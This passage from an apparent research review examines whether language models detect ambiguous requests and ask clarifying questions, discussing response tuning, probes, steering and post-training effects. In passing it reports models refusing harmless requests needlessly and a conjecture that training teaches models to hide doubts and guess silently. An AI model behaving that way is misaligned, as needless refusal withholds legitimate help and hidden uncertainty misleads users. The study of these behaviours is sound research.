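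Hewitt and colleagues tested two less interesting explanations. Some training replies begin by restating the request, which could teach the model to link requests with replies. They had GPT-4 rewrite the 99 replies that did this, and OLMo's win rate barely changed. The "user" and "assistant" markers might also have cued the model's behavior, but replacing them with "A" and "B" only lowered Llama-2's win rate from 43.3% to 41.8%.

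They then tested whether untuned models link requests to their responses. For a given request, they compared the probability of its real response with that of a response to some other request. Llama-2-7B gave the real response the higher probability 80.4% of the time before any tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning. The base model could already match responses to requests, but it gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either response.

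Training on an unrelated task, 1,000 maths word problems, had a similar but weaker effect. Llama-2-7B then won 23.7% of comparisons and answered ordinary questions in prose. Training on chess games did not have this effect, because the model replied to almost everything with chess moves.

Hewitt and colleagues wrote an adapter by hand instead of training one. It made the reply more likely to end as it grew longer, penalised repeated words, and changed the probabilities of 15 words and symbols. With it, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons.

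One of those 15 changes made "What" about 150 times less likely as an opening word, relative to words the adapter left alone. The adapter cut "I" by the same factor. Hewitt and colleagues had noticed that base models use "I", "We" and "should" to refuse requests for no good reason. They probably included "What" because base models tend to follow a question with another question. Many clarifying questions also begin with "What", so this method suppresses some of the behaviour that a study of ambiguity would measure.

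### Why response tuning is not neutral about asking

Neither An and colleagues nor Hewitt and colleagues reported a test on ambiguous requests. In their main comparisons, they judged single replies, as trainers do in preference training, so any benefit from a clarifying question would not have shown up.

Response tuning also affects how often a model asks. In an idealised version, it multiplies the probability of each type of reply by a factor that is the same for every request:

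p(reply | request) after tuning ∝ p(reply | request) before tuning × factor(reply)

Suppose a base model's odds of asking instead of answering are 1 to 50 after an ambiguous request and 1 to 500 after a clear one. If the training replies contain few questions, tuning might make the odds five times smaller, at 1 to 250 and 1 to 2,500. The model's odds of asking are still ten times higher when the request is ambiguous, so it still distinguishes the two kinds of request. But a test with 100 ambiguous requests would probably find no questions, and a researcher might conclude that the model couldn't recognize ambiguity.

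Real training does not follow the formula exactly, but the formula suggests that the training replies largely set how often the model asks for clarification, while pretraining largely determines which requests it asks about.

### CLAM: ambiguity as text completion

Kuhn and colleagues tested CLAM, a method whose early steps don't require conversation because each is written as text for the model to continue. They wrote an ambiguous version of each of 200 trivia questions. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" In other questions, they replaced a noun with a broader one.

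The method then has four steps.

1. The model reads five questions, each followed by "This question is ambiguous: True" or "False", and then the new question with the label missing. The probability it gives to "True" is the measure of ambiguity.
2. If that probability is high, the prompt continues with a statement that the bot has to ask a clarifying question, and the model writes one.
3. A second copy of a language model, which has seen the clear twin, plays the user and replies.
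4. The model answers the original question with the whole exchange in view.

With a plain prompt, text-davinci-002 correctly answered 34.3% of a mix of ambiguous and clear questions. Telling it that the bot asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous raised the score only to 37.5%, because the model still rarely asked. CLAM raised the score to 54.4%, after a deduction for needless questions.

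Davinci, the only true base model in the study, was less reliable at detecting ambiguity but wrote clarifying questions about as well. When it played the user in longer conversations, it gave a correct clarification in 67% of cases, compared with 98.7% for text-davinci-002. The two models' different pretraining may explain this gap.

Two features of the design probably made the task easier for davinci. Most of the ambiguous trivia questions are missing a referent, which a model can detect from the wording alone, as when a question uses "she" but mentions nobody. By contrast, noticing the ambiguity in "Who played Annie?" requires knowing that there are several films. Kuhn and colleagues avoided AmbigQA because they considered its ambiguities too subtle. The prompt for generating clarifying questions may also have shown the model what to write. According to the main text, the prompt for the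 trivia set had no examples, but the version in the appendix has two, including "Who is he?" in reply to a question about a moon landing.

Kuhn and colleagues included davinci with the plain prompt in their comparison, but their reported results don't show how often a base model asks for clarification on its own. They reported detection as an AUROC, the chance that a random ambiguous question gets a higher score than a random clear one. If a model simply asks or doesn't ask, with rate *a* on ambiguous questions and *c* on clear ones, the AUROC is 0.5 + (*a* − *c*)/2. A model that never asks scores 0.5, and so does one that always asks. A model that asks for clarification on 5% of ambiguous questions and 1% of clear ones scores 0.52, which is easily mistaken for the score of a model that never asks.

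### Refusal as a comparison

Base models refuse some harmful requests, although many researchers used to assume that refusal came entirely from post-training. Refusing resembles asking a clarifying question, since in both cases the model withholds an answer. When researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B, the models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The researchers also computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it to the base models' states made them refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in Gemma and Qwen, but not in LLaMA 1.

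An and colleagues showed that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without seeing any in training. They trained models on 1,000 ordinary responses mixed with 100, 200 or 500 refusals, leaving out the requests. With 500 refusals, Gemma-2-9B refused 88% of harmful requests, compared with 42% with none and 92% when trained on pairs of requests and responses. The 500-refusal and paired versions each also refused about three in ten harmless requests worded like harmful ones. The smaller Gemma-2-2B refused only 45% of harmful requests, compared with 90% when trained on pairs, so the ability to apply refusals to the right requests seems to depend on the base model. The refusals did contain hints about the requests, because they explained what was wrong with them, for example that they involved harming animals.

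There is also evidence that post-training adds something new. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. Their method learns a shared dictionary of features, which are patterns in the internal states that each correspond to a concept, and looks for features that only the chat model uses. An earlier version of the method had found many, but most of them also existed in the base model. After correcting for this, they still found features specific to the chat model, including several for refusal. A base model that already refuses may therefore still acquire new mechanisms for refusal in later training.

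To match the evidence on refusal, researchers would have to show that a base model asks clarifying questions without a prompt that tells it to, and asks them more often after ambiguous requests than clear ones. The questions would also have to distinguish between the request's possible meanings, because a base model could write "What do you mean?" without identifying them, much as LLaMA 1 often refused by claiming that it didn't understand. Finally, researchers would have to find a direction in the chat model's hidden states that distinguishes ambiguous requests from clear ones, and show that the base model asks clarifying questions when they add this direction to its states and stops when they remove it.

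### Chat data in pretraining

These results all depend on the assumption that a base model has learned only from ordinary text, which is less certain for recent models. Developers collect pretraining text from the web, where people have posted ChatGPT conversations since late 2022. Some developers also add instruction data on purpose, which Hewitt and colleagues describe as increasingly common. Alibaba reports that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. A recent base model that refuses politely could therefore be imitating an assistant. LLaMA 1, which Meta pretrained on text from before ChatGPT, refused about half the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt.

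An and colleagues argued that their base models had seen little chat data in the format they used, since the models almost never gave acceptable replies before tuning. But the models may have seen conversations in other formats, which they might fail to connect with unfamiliar markers. The results for OLMo-7B are better evidence, because its developers did not intentionally include instruction data in its pretraining, and response tuning worked about as well on it as on the other models. Conversations copied from the web could still have been included by accident.

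Leaked chat data would make a base model look better at refusing than ordinary text had made it, but could make it look worse at asking clarifying questions. Su and Cardie found that even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. A base model that has read many such conversations may have learned to guess instead of asking. If a recent base model rarely asks, the cause could therefore be leaked chat data rather than a failure of ordinary text to teach asking. Davinci dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so its ability to detect ambiguity and write clarifying questions on request must have come from text that people wrote.

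### The missing experiment

No study appears to have published a direct count of how often untuned models ask clarifying questions. Researchers could make this count at each stage of OLMo-2's training, since the model is available from every stage. Its pretraining data are also public, so they could search them for chat transcripts. A model from before ChatGPT, such as LLaMA 1, would be a useful check.

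The requests should come in pairs, one ambiguous or underspecified and one clear. Kuhn and colleagues' trivia questions have this form, but the ambiguous ones are mostly easy to spot. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) introduced VagueBench, which removes details from complete requests, so each complete request can serve as a control for its vague version. With no instruction to ask, Qwen3.5-27B asked a clarifying question for 1.6% of the requests in one part of the benchmark and 2.0% in another, where two human annotators nearly always thought a question was needed. The annotators saw the complete request next to the vague one, which may have made the missing details more obvious. The researchers attribute the model's low rate to suppression, but without an untuned version for comparison, they can't rule out that it never learned to ask.

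Every stage of the model should get the same requests under the same conditions:

| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A template with no examples | How often the model asks by default |
| A prompt with several replies, none of them a clarifying question, and no requests | Whether the model asks once it knows the format |
| Response tuning on complete answers only | Whether asking survives training that contains no questions |
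| Response tuning on complete answers mixed with clarifying questions, all without their requests | Whether the model knows which requests call for a question |

The last condition copies An and colleagues' experiment on refusals. If 200 of 1,200 training replies are clarifying questions, a model that learned to recognise ambiguity in pretraining will ask mainly after ambiguous requests, while a model that can't recognise it will ask about as often after clear ones. The clarifying questions in the training data should cover different subjects from the test, since one that lists the *Annie* films would give away the answer.

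Human raters should count the clarifying questions without knowing which model wrote each reply. They should count a question only if it asks the user about the request, and leave out repeated questions, invented quiz questions and questions the model goes on to answer as the user. The sample has to be large because the rates are probably low. Measuring a rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 independent replies for each model and condition.

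Hewitt and colleagues' ranking test doesn't require generating text. Researchers could use it to compare the probability a base model assigns to "Which version do you mean?" after "Who played Annie?" and after "Who played Annie in the 1999 film?" If the probability were much higher after the ambiguous request, the model would have learned something about when the question is appropriate, even if it never generated one.

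The suppression hypothesis predicts that the base model asks clarifying questions more often than the later versions do under the same template. Under the latent hypothesis, the base model might rarely ask by default, but it would ask about the right requests after response tuning on questions without the requests that prompted them. Under the teaching hypothesis, that tuning would make the model ask at random, and it would learn when to ask only from training on requests paired with questions.

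## Whether models can tell that a request is ambiguous

A model can ask for clarification on the right requests only if it can tell which ones are ambiguous. Researchers test this by asking the model whether a request is ambiguous or by looking for that information in its internal states. Most of these tests use questions from AmbigQA, so the results depend partly on how that dataset defines ambiguity.

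### What AmbigQA counts as ambiguous

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) started from questions that people had typed into Google. Paid workers searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. If they found more than one, the question counted as ambiguous, and they rewrote it for each answer with as few edits as possible. Over half of the questions in the development and test sets were ambiguous.

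A question's ambiguity often becomes apparent only after some reading about its subject. "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone movie come out?" looks clear, but Wikipedia gives a London premiere on 4 November 2001 and a cinema release on 16 November. In a sample of 100 questions, 39% were unclear about which event the user meant, 27% about which property (such as whether a count of episodes includes a special), and 23% about which person or thing. A model can notice such an ambiguity from the question alone only if it knows the facts that create it.

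A "clear" label means only that the workers found a single answer. Two workers given the same question often found different answers, and their lists scored 60.8 for agreement, where 100 means identical lists. For the training portion, Min and colleagues used one worker per question instead of two workers and a checker, and the share of ambiguous questions fell to 47%, presumably because one person misses more. Some of AmbigQA's "clear" questions are therefore ambiguous, and a model loses marks for correctly saying so.

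### Asking models for a verdict

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. They asked each of ten models to answer every question and, separately, to judge whether it was ambiguous, explain why and list the possible interpretations. Eight of the ten models correctly labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, which is the basis for the claim that models "know" when a question is ambiguous.

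These figures leave out the clear questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on clear ones. A model that calls every question ambiguous scores 50%, and so does one that guesses at random. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy, calculated from Su and Cardie's results, with and without the Wikipedia passages that they supplied in a second version of the test.

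| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 59% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 55% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 52% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 56% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 60% | 62% |
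| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 54% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 51% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 52% | 56% |

Without passages, the models average 56%, 6 points above guessing. With this many questions, the margin of error is about 3 points, so GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Qwen models may not be distinguishing ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones at all. The best models do distinguish them, but weakly.

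Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates how well a judge tells two kinds of thing apart from how readily the judge says yes. Its measure of the former is

d′ = z(share of ambiguous questions called ambiguous) − z(share of clear questions called ambiguous),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. For GPT-4o, d′ is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. For GPT-4, it is −1.04 − (−1.56), or about 0.53. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous and GPT-4 only 15%, yet they told the two kinds apart about equally well. GPT-4o just said "ambiguous" far more often.

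The prompt may have encouraged that answer. It described an ambiguous question as one that might lack "sufficient context to determine the intended meaning", which is true of most short search queries. Su and Cardie also had the models judge AmbigQA's rewrites, in which workers had added the missing detail so that each question had one answer. GPT-4o still called about 65% of the rewrites ambiguous, down 15 points from the original questions, and GPT-4.1 about 52%, down 23 points.

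Label errors can explain only part of the low scores. If a fifth of the AmbigQA questions labelled clear were really ambiguous, a perfect judge would still match 80% of the "clear" labels and all of the "ambiguous" labels, for a balanced accuracy of 90%.

Su and Cardie also looked at the reasons the models gave when they correctly called a question ambiguous. Compared with humans, nearly all the models more often said that several people or things shared a name, and less often pointed to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be about a continent or a single battle.

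### What retrieved passages change

Wikipedia passages helped models spot ambiguity only a little, which is surprising if ambiguity often shows only after reading Wikipedia. Balanced accuracy rose for nine of the ten models, by 4 points on average over all ten. Su and Cardie attribute the small gain to models treating the presence of passages as a sign that the question has an answer, and so calling it clear. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation well. With passages, it called 36% of clear questions ambiguous, down from 62%, and 62% of ambiguous questions, down from 80%.

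A general shift towards "clear" cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not raise d′, and GPT-4o's d′ rose from 0.55 to about 0.68. Claude Sonnet improved on both kinds of question. At least some models seem to have detected a little evidence of other readings in the passages.

Passages helped more with answering, raising the models' average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But the passages made models even less likely to ask for clarification, so a system that searches before it answers may more often guess what the user means without saying so than one that answers from memory.

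### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

When they had to answer the questions, the models almost never asked for clarification, and those that asked most often did not always choose the ambiguous questions. Without passages, Claude Haiku asked for clarification on 4.9% of ambiguous questions and 5.4% of clear ones, and Qwen2.5 14B on 1.9% and 2.8%. Only Claude Sonnet was clearly selective, asking on 2.3% of ambiguous questions (about 13) and 0.2% of clear ones (about 1). With passages, Haiku asked less often but more selectively, on 2.4% of ambiguous questions and 0.5% of clear ones.

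An appendix to the study gives the models' accuracy under a setting labelled "refuse if ambiguous". GPT-4o's accuracy on ambiguous questions went from 53.4% to 53.6%, but it would have fallen sharply if the model had refused the 80% of them that it could label as ambiguous. None of the other OpenAI models changed by more than 4 points. So a lack of permission to refuse does not fully explain why the models didn't point out ambiguity. Either the instruction was too weak, or the models' judgments in the judging task had little to do with how they approached the answering task.

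Su and Cardie's explanation is that reward teaches models to hide their doubts. They trained no models, so this is a conjecture, but preference data that disfavour clarifying questions could have this effect. A model might also notice the ambiguity and reasonably guess, since most people who ask when a Harry Potter film came out want the cinema release date.

Some of the ten models were also old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The ages of the Claude models are uncertain because the main text calls them Claude 3.5 but one appendix table lists them as Claude 4.5.

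In an independent check, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Detect Before You Disambiguate*) asked three newer open models whether questions were ambiguous and scored each question by the probability of "yes". They call these models "base LLMs", but all three were instruction-tuned. On 500 AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage, the AUROC was 0.50 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.53 for Qwen3 4B and 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so these scores are at the bottom of Su and Cardie's range.

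Gemma did much better, at 0.72, on questions about photographs in which a phrase could refer to more than one thing. The photographs show the alternatives, so the model does not have to recall them. A small Qwen model scored 0.36 on the same photographs, which is worse than chance. It gave "yes" a higher probability for the clear questions than for the ambiguous ones.

### Reading a model's internal states

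A poor verdict doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. While it reads a question, a language model computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. Researchers call each position in the list a neuron and the whole list a hidden state. A probe is a separate classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The usual kind computes

p(ambiguous) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b),

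where the h values are the hidden state, the w values and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe then sorts new questions correctly, the hidden states contain something that differs between the two groups. That could be the ambiguity itself or anything that happens to go with it, and the model may not use it at all.

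Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*. They averaged the hidden state over each question's tokens, using the 14th layer by default. They trained each probe on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions and tested it on 1,000 of each.

On AmbigQA, the probes correctly classified 91% to 95% of the questions as ambiguous or unambiguous. When the researchers prompted the same models to classify the questions themselves, including with CLAM's example-based prompt, accuracy was between 48% and 60%. A probe that used only one neuron in Mistral or Gemma, or three in Llama, was still right about 90% of the time. The same neurons also worked on SituatedQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on the time or place.

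The evidence that the models represent ambiguity but fail to report it is weaker than it looks, because the clear questions were rewrites of the ambiguous ones with a detail added. For example, "the All-Star game 2018" became "the NBA All-Star game in 2018". Min and colleagues found that the most common edits to AmbigQA questions included adding numbers such as years. A probe could therefore score well by detecting which questions are longer or contain more dates. Zhang and colleagues did not report how well a classifier does using only length or word counts.

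Averaging makes length especially easy to detect. Many language models have a few neurons that take enormous, nearly constant values, called massive activations, at the first token of any input. If the average includes that token, such a neuron's value for a question of *n* tokens is roughly the constant divided by *n*, so it measures length. Researchers have listed Llama's three ambiguity neurons, numbers 788, 1384 and 4062, as massive activations in Llama 3 8B. These neurons were therefore quite likely responding to the question's length and not to its ambiguity.

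Two other results fit this explanation. The probes reached nearly full accuracy before the fifth layer, which is early for a judgement that may depend on knowing how many films have the same title. They also transferred between AmbigQA and SituatedQA, where the clear versions of questions have an added detail. To check for false alarms, Zhang and colleagues ran the probes that used only these neurons on 1,000 trivia questions, and the probes classified 89% to 98% of them as clear. But trivia questions tend to be long and detailed, so a probe that only measured length would also pass this test.

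A fairer test would use AmbigQA's original questions for which workers found a single answer, because they come from the same source as the ambiguous questions and nobody has added anything to them. Su and Cardie's models had to distinguish these from the ambiguous ones, which is one reason their scores are not comparable with the probes'. Showing whether a signal for ambiguity comes from pretraining would also require running the probes on the base versions of the three models, which their developers have published.

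### Steering a model towards caution

A probe can't show that a model uses a signal, so Zhang and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly. They took 100 ambiguous questions to which a model had responded with caution and 100 clear questions, and calculated the main direction in which the hidden states varied across the two groups. They then added a multiple of this direction to the hidden state, a method called steering, while the model read 500 ambiguous questions per dataset that it had originally answered directly.

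| AmbigQA questions no longer answered directly | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only the one or three ambiguity neurons | 18.0% | 52.0% | 13.2% |
| Steering all neurons | 68.8% | 62.8% | 53.6% |

Steering in the opposite direction turned between 18% (Gemma) and 56% (Llama) of cautious responses back into direct answers, so these directions affect what the models do.

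It is less clear that these results concern ambiguity. The two groups of questions differed both in whether they were ambiguous and in how the model had responded, so the direction may just make a model more cautious. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing the steering on clear questions. If it made the model refuse those too, the effect would have little to do with noticing that a question has several readings.

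Their measure of caution, or "abstention", also combined clarifying questions with refusals and disclaimers. In the three examples they give, none of the steered models' replies contains a question. Mistral replies that the question about who has won the most men's World Cups is not straightforward, Llama that it cannot search for a YouTube video, and Gemma that it has no real-time information about the prime minister of Iraq. Steering made the models less likely to answer, as adding a refusal direction did in the experiments on harmful requests, but there is no sign that it made them ask which meaning the user intended.

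### Detecting missing information in conversations

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, ran the word-count comparison that Zhang and colleagues left out. They studied requests with missing information, such as maths problems that omit a quantity needed to solve them, rather than requests with several possible readings. Their six main models were all instruction-tuned, although the paper calls four of them "base models" at one point.

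On single questions, the probes' average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98 when they were tested on the kind of question they had been trained on. A probe trained on one set of maths problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another. Word counts could not explain these results, because in one maths set, where each unsolvable problem is a lightly edited version of a solvable one, a classifier that used only word counts scored 0.24. Tuned models therefore seem to represent that a problem lacks something it needs, in a form that a simple classifier can detect.

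The researchers then tested whether the signal carried over to dialogue. They built 504 conversations in which a user reveals the requirements of a task one message at a time, and kept 423 after eight of the researchers checked them. The tasks were to solve maths problems, write short Python functions or write sentences from data. Each point in a conversation counts as underspecified until the user has given enough information to complete the task.

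Probes trained on single questions transferred poorly. In the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models tested. They usually classified the request as complete one or two messages too early, so an assistant relying on them would have stopped asking clarifying questions too soon.

Probes trained on the conversations did much better, at about 0.93. But much of the answer can be predicted from a requirement's position in the conversation, since late messages usually complete the task. When the researchers compared only points at the same message number, the probes averaged about 0.80. A classifier that counted the words in the user's messages scored 0.79. The hidden states contained the information, but it could also be recovered from the text without a language model.

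### Acting on the probe

Kamiński and colleagues also used the probe to decide when the model should ask a question. When the probe rated a request as probably underspecified, a fixed prompt instructed the model to ask one question about the most important missing requirement. A simulated user then replied with a requirement it had not yet revealed. They compared this method with a prompt that restated everything the user had said, before the model gave its final answer, and with an ideal detector that always correctly identified whether a request was underspecified.

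| Tasks completed correctly | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Asking when the probe says to | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Asking when the ideal detector says to | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Restating the user's messages | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

Between 74% and 88% of the probe's questions came at points where something was missing, compared with about 55% of questions asked at random. Yet the probe significantly improved results for only two of the four models and made Qwen's worse. Even the ideal detector did not help Qwen, so better detection would not have fixed its results.

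One reason is that the user in these conversations supplies the remaining requirements whether or not the model asks. A model that answers too early usually corrects itself once they arrive, so answering early does little harm. Asking might help much more in a conversation where the user would leave if the model didn't ask. Kamiński and colleagues think the main remaining limit is how models use the replies, which is the last of the five steps in handling an ambiguous request.

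On single questions, the model could not ask for clarification, so the probe made it decline to answer instead. This scored 15 to 21 points higher than no intervention, but 5 to 9 points lower than a one-line prompt telling the model to abstain when necessary. The researchers did not steer the models, so their results don't show whether the models use what the probes detect.

### Ambiguous words and vague words

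Missing information and multiple readings may call for different processing, and a study of models with no post-training suggests that models already process them differently after pretraining. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes or simple children's stories. They replaced each chosen pair of words in the training text with a single invented word. "Structalade" stood for both "structure" and "marmalade", which have unrelated meanings, so it was ambiguous. "Papango" stood for both "mango" and "papaya", so it was underspecified, like "fruit".

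They then compared hidden states for sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one" with those for versions ending in a clue, such as "like the other marmalade". Replacing "one" with "marmalade" moved the hidden state towards that of a sentence about marmalade, mostly in the middle layers. For words like "papango", adding a clue made almost no difference. When the context gave no clue, the ambiguous words' hidden states were closer to those of the more common meaning.

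These results show that learning to predict text is enough to teach a model to settle an ambiguous word from its context. They also suggest that a base model might tend to guess silently because it already leans towards the more common meaning. With a vague word such as "fruit", the model may have little reason to settle on a meaning, because it can often continue the text without knowing whether the fruit was a mango or a papaya. Similarly, a model asked for a picture of a family at breakfast could process the whole request without registering that it doesn't describe the table.

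The contrast between the two kinds of word may be partly an artefact, because Regneri and colleagues chose pairs with very similar meanings for the vague words, so the hidden states could not change much. The models also handled only single words in a narrow range of text, which is very different from working out what a user wants.

### Representing something and reporting it

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions to examine the gap between what a model represents and what it answers, though he did not test ambiguity. His main task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, which has the advantage that the right answer is always known.

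Probes separated human text from AI-written text well, and so did a classifier based on short word sequences. The models' own answers did not, and the models often rated human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering d′ by 0.34. In the two models for which Laubrock had a version from each stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning.

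Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, in which models judged whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Probes could read the right answer almost perfectly from every model, but several base models still answered poorly, and post-training largely fixed this. Post-training can therefore improve or worsen how well a model's answers reflect information it already had.

GPT-4o's weak verdicts on ambiguity could mean that it barely represents whether a question is ambiguous, or that it represents this well but its training has left it poor at saying so. The AmbigQA probes would support the second explanation only if they were detecting ambiguity and not length. Poor verdicts from a base model would not prove that pretraining taught it nothing about ambiguity, either, since the base models in Laubrock's study encoded whether a statement was true in their hidden states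 and still judged it incorrectly.

Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages, where they matched what a probe trained on news texts would predict. Similarly, teaching a model to flag ambiguous search questions could improve its judgements of those questions but worsen its judgements of other requests, such as instructions for writing code.

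## How training changes the spread of readings across repeated answers

A model's uncertainty about a request can also show in how much its answers vary when it answers the same request many times. Researchers can measure this variation without asking the model to judge the request or looking at its internal states. The method also works on base models if the prompt includes a few worked examples, so it can be used to compare stages of training. If a base model's answers cover three readings of a request and those of the assistant built from it cover one, post-training has narrowed the range of readings that pretraining produced.

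Suppose a model answers "Who played Annie?" 20 times. Ten answers name the star of the 1982 film, six the star of the 1999 film and four the star of the 2014 film. Researchers summarise such a split by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that take reading i. Here H is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464, or about 1.49 bits. If a second model names the 1982 star 19 times and the 1999 star once, its entropy is about 0.29 bits, and a model that never varies scores 0. Raising 2 to the power of H gives an effective number of readings, which is 2.8 for the first model and 1.2 for the second.

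The difference affects whether a model asks for clarification. If users mean the three films in the proportions 50, 30 and 20, asking "Which version?" is worth 0.5. A model that puts 95% on the 1982 film would estimate that value at 0.05 and would hardly ever ask.

The spread also depends on how researchers sample. Most of them lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors likely answers, which makes those answers even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so 50%, 30% and 20% become about 66%, 24% and 10%. If one reading has a probability of 5% and the other 95%, the less likely one appears in only about one answer in 360.

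A wide spread can also mean ignorance. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(answer | reading) × p(reading | question), summed over the readings.

A model's answers can vary because it doesn't know the answer, even if it reads the question only one way. A model that has never heard of *Annie* might name 20 different actresses while interpreting the question as being about a single film. Cole and colleagues used the spread of answers, among other signals, to predict which AmbigQA questions were ambiguous. Their best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. They tested PaLM, a base model from Google, so a base model's answers are hardly a better guide to ambiguity than the judgments of tuned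 assistants.

### Thirteen versions of one model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks how the spread of answers changes from one training stage to the next. It compares 13 versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. All 13 descend from one base model, so differences in pretraining cannot explain the results. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers averaged the distance between pairs of answers. This average is 0 when all 16 answers mean the same thing.

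The versions were trained in three ways. The "Think" route began with supervised training on 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, followed by preference training with DPO and then reinforcement learning. The "Instruct" route started from the Think model after its supervised stage and added a second supervised round on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by its own preference training and reinforcement learning. The "RL-Zero" route applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

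| Share of the base model's diversity that remained | After supervised training | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93% |

On the Think route, supervised training caused nearly all the loss of diversity in readings. On the Instruct route, the second supervised round restored some of the lost diversity, and preference training then reduced it by 23 points. Neither route as a whole had its main loss in the later stages, although Su and Cardie's conjecture that reward teaches models to hide their doubts would predict this.

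Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the routes to the data. They argue that two teachers produce similar answers, so a model trained to imitate them learns a narrow range, while a model trained on several sources has more variety for DPO to remove. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two data mixtures that differ in content as well as breadth, and the Instruct model did not start its supervised training from the base model.

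RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. The training rewarded results that can be checked, such as a correct maths answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about RLHF. The training also changed the model less. On school maths problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, the RL-Zero versions 50% to 61%, and the finished Think model 93%.

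Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. For example, a base model that gets a sum wrong in seven different ways has diverse answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among only the correct answers on six tasks where answers can be checked. By this measure, 83% of the decline in diversity remained in an instruction-following test, 57% to 64% in maths, and less than 10% in one programming test, where the decline came almost entirely from the removal of mistakes.

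The 15 tasks cover summarising, programming, reasoning, following instructions, story writing and contested topics, and none consists of ambiguous requests. Some of the open-ended prompts are probably underspecified, but their possible readings are not labelled, so the results show only that answers grew more alike. The answers might have settled on one reading, or on one way of presenting several readings.

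*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base models with instruction-tuned ones on ambiguous Chinese sentences, using 50 sampled translations per model. Translation is a useful test because a translator often has to commit to one meaning. The base models kept more of the uncertainty between readings, while the tuned models leaned towards the dominant one. Even the base models did not vary on every ambiguous sentence, which the researchers attribute to how common each reading is in ordinary language. The tuned models' preference for the common reading may often be correct, and translating a sentence is not the same as working out what a user wants.

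### Confidence after tuning

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages something similar, because the best prediction for a word that follows half the time is a probability of 50%. Cole and colleagues tested whether calibration survives instruction tuning by comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, on questions that were not in Flan-PaLM's tuning data.

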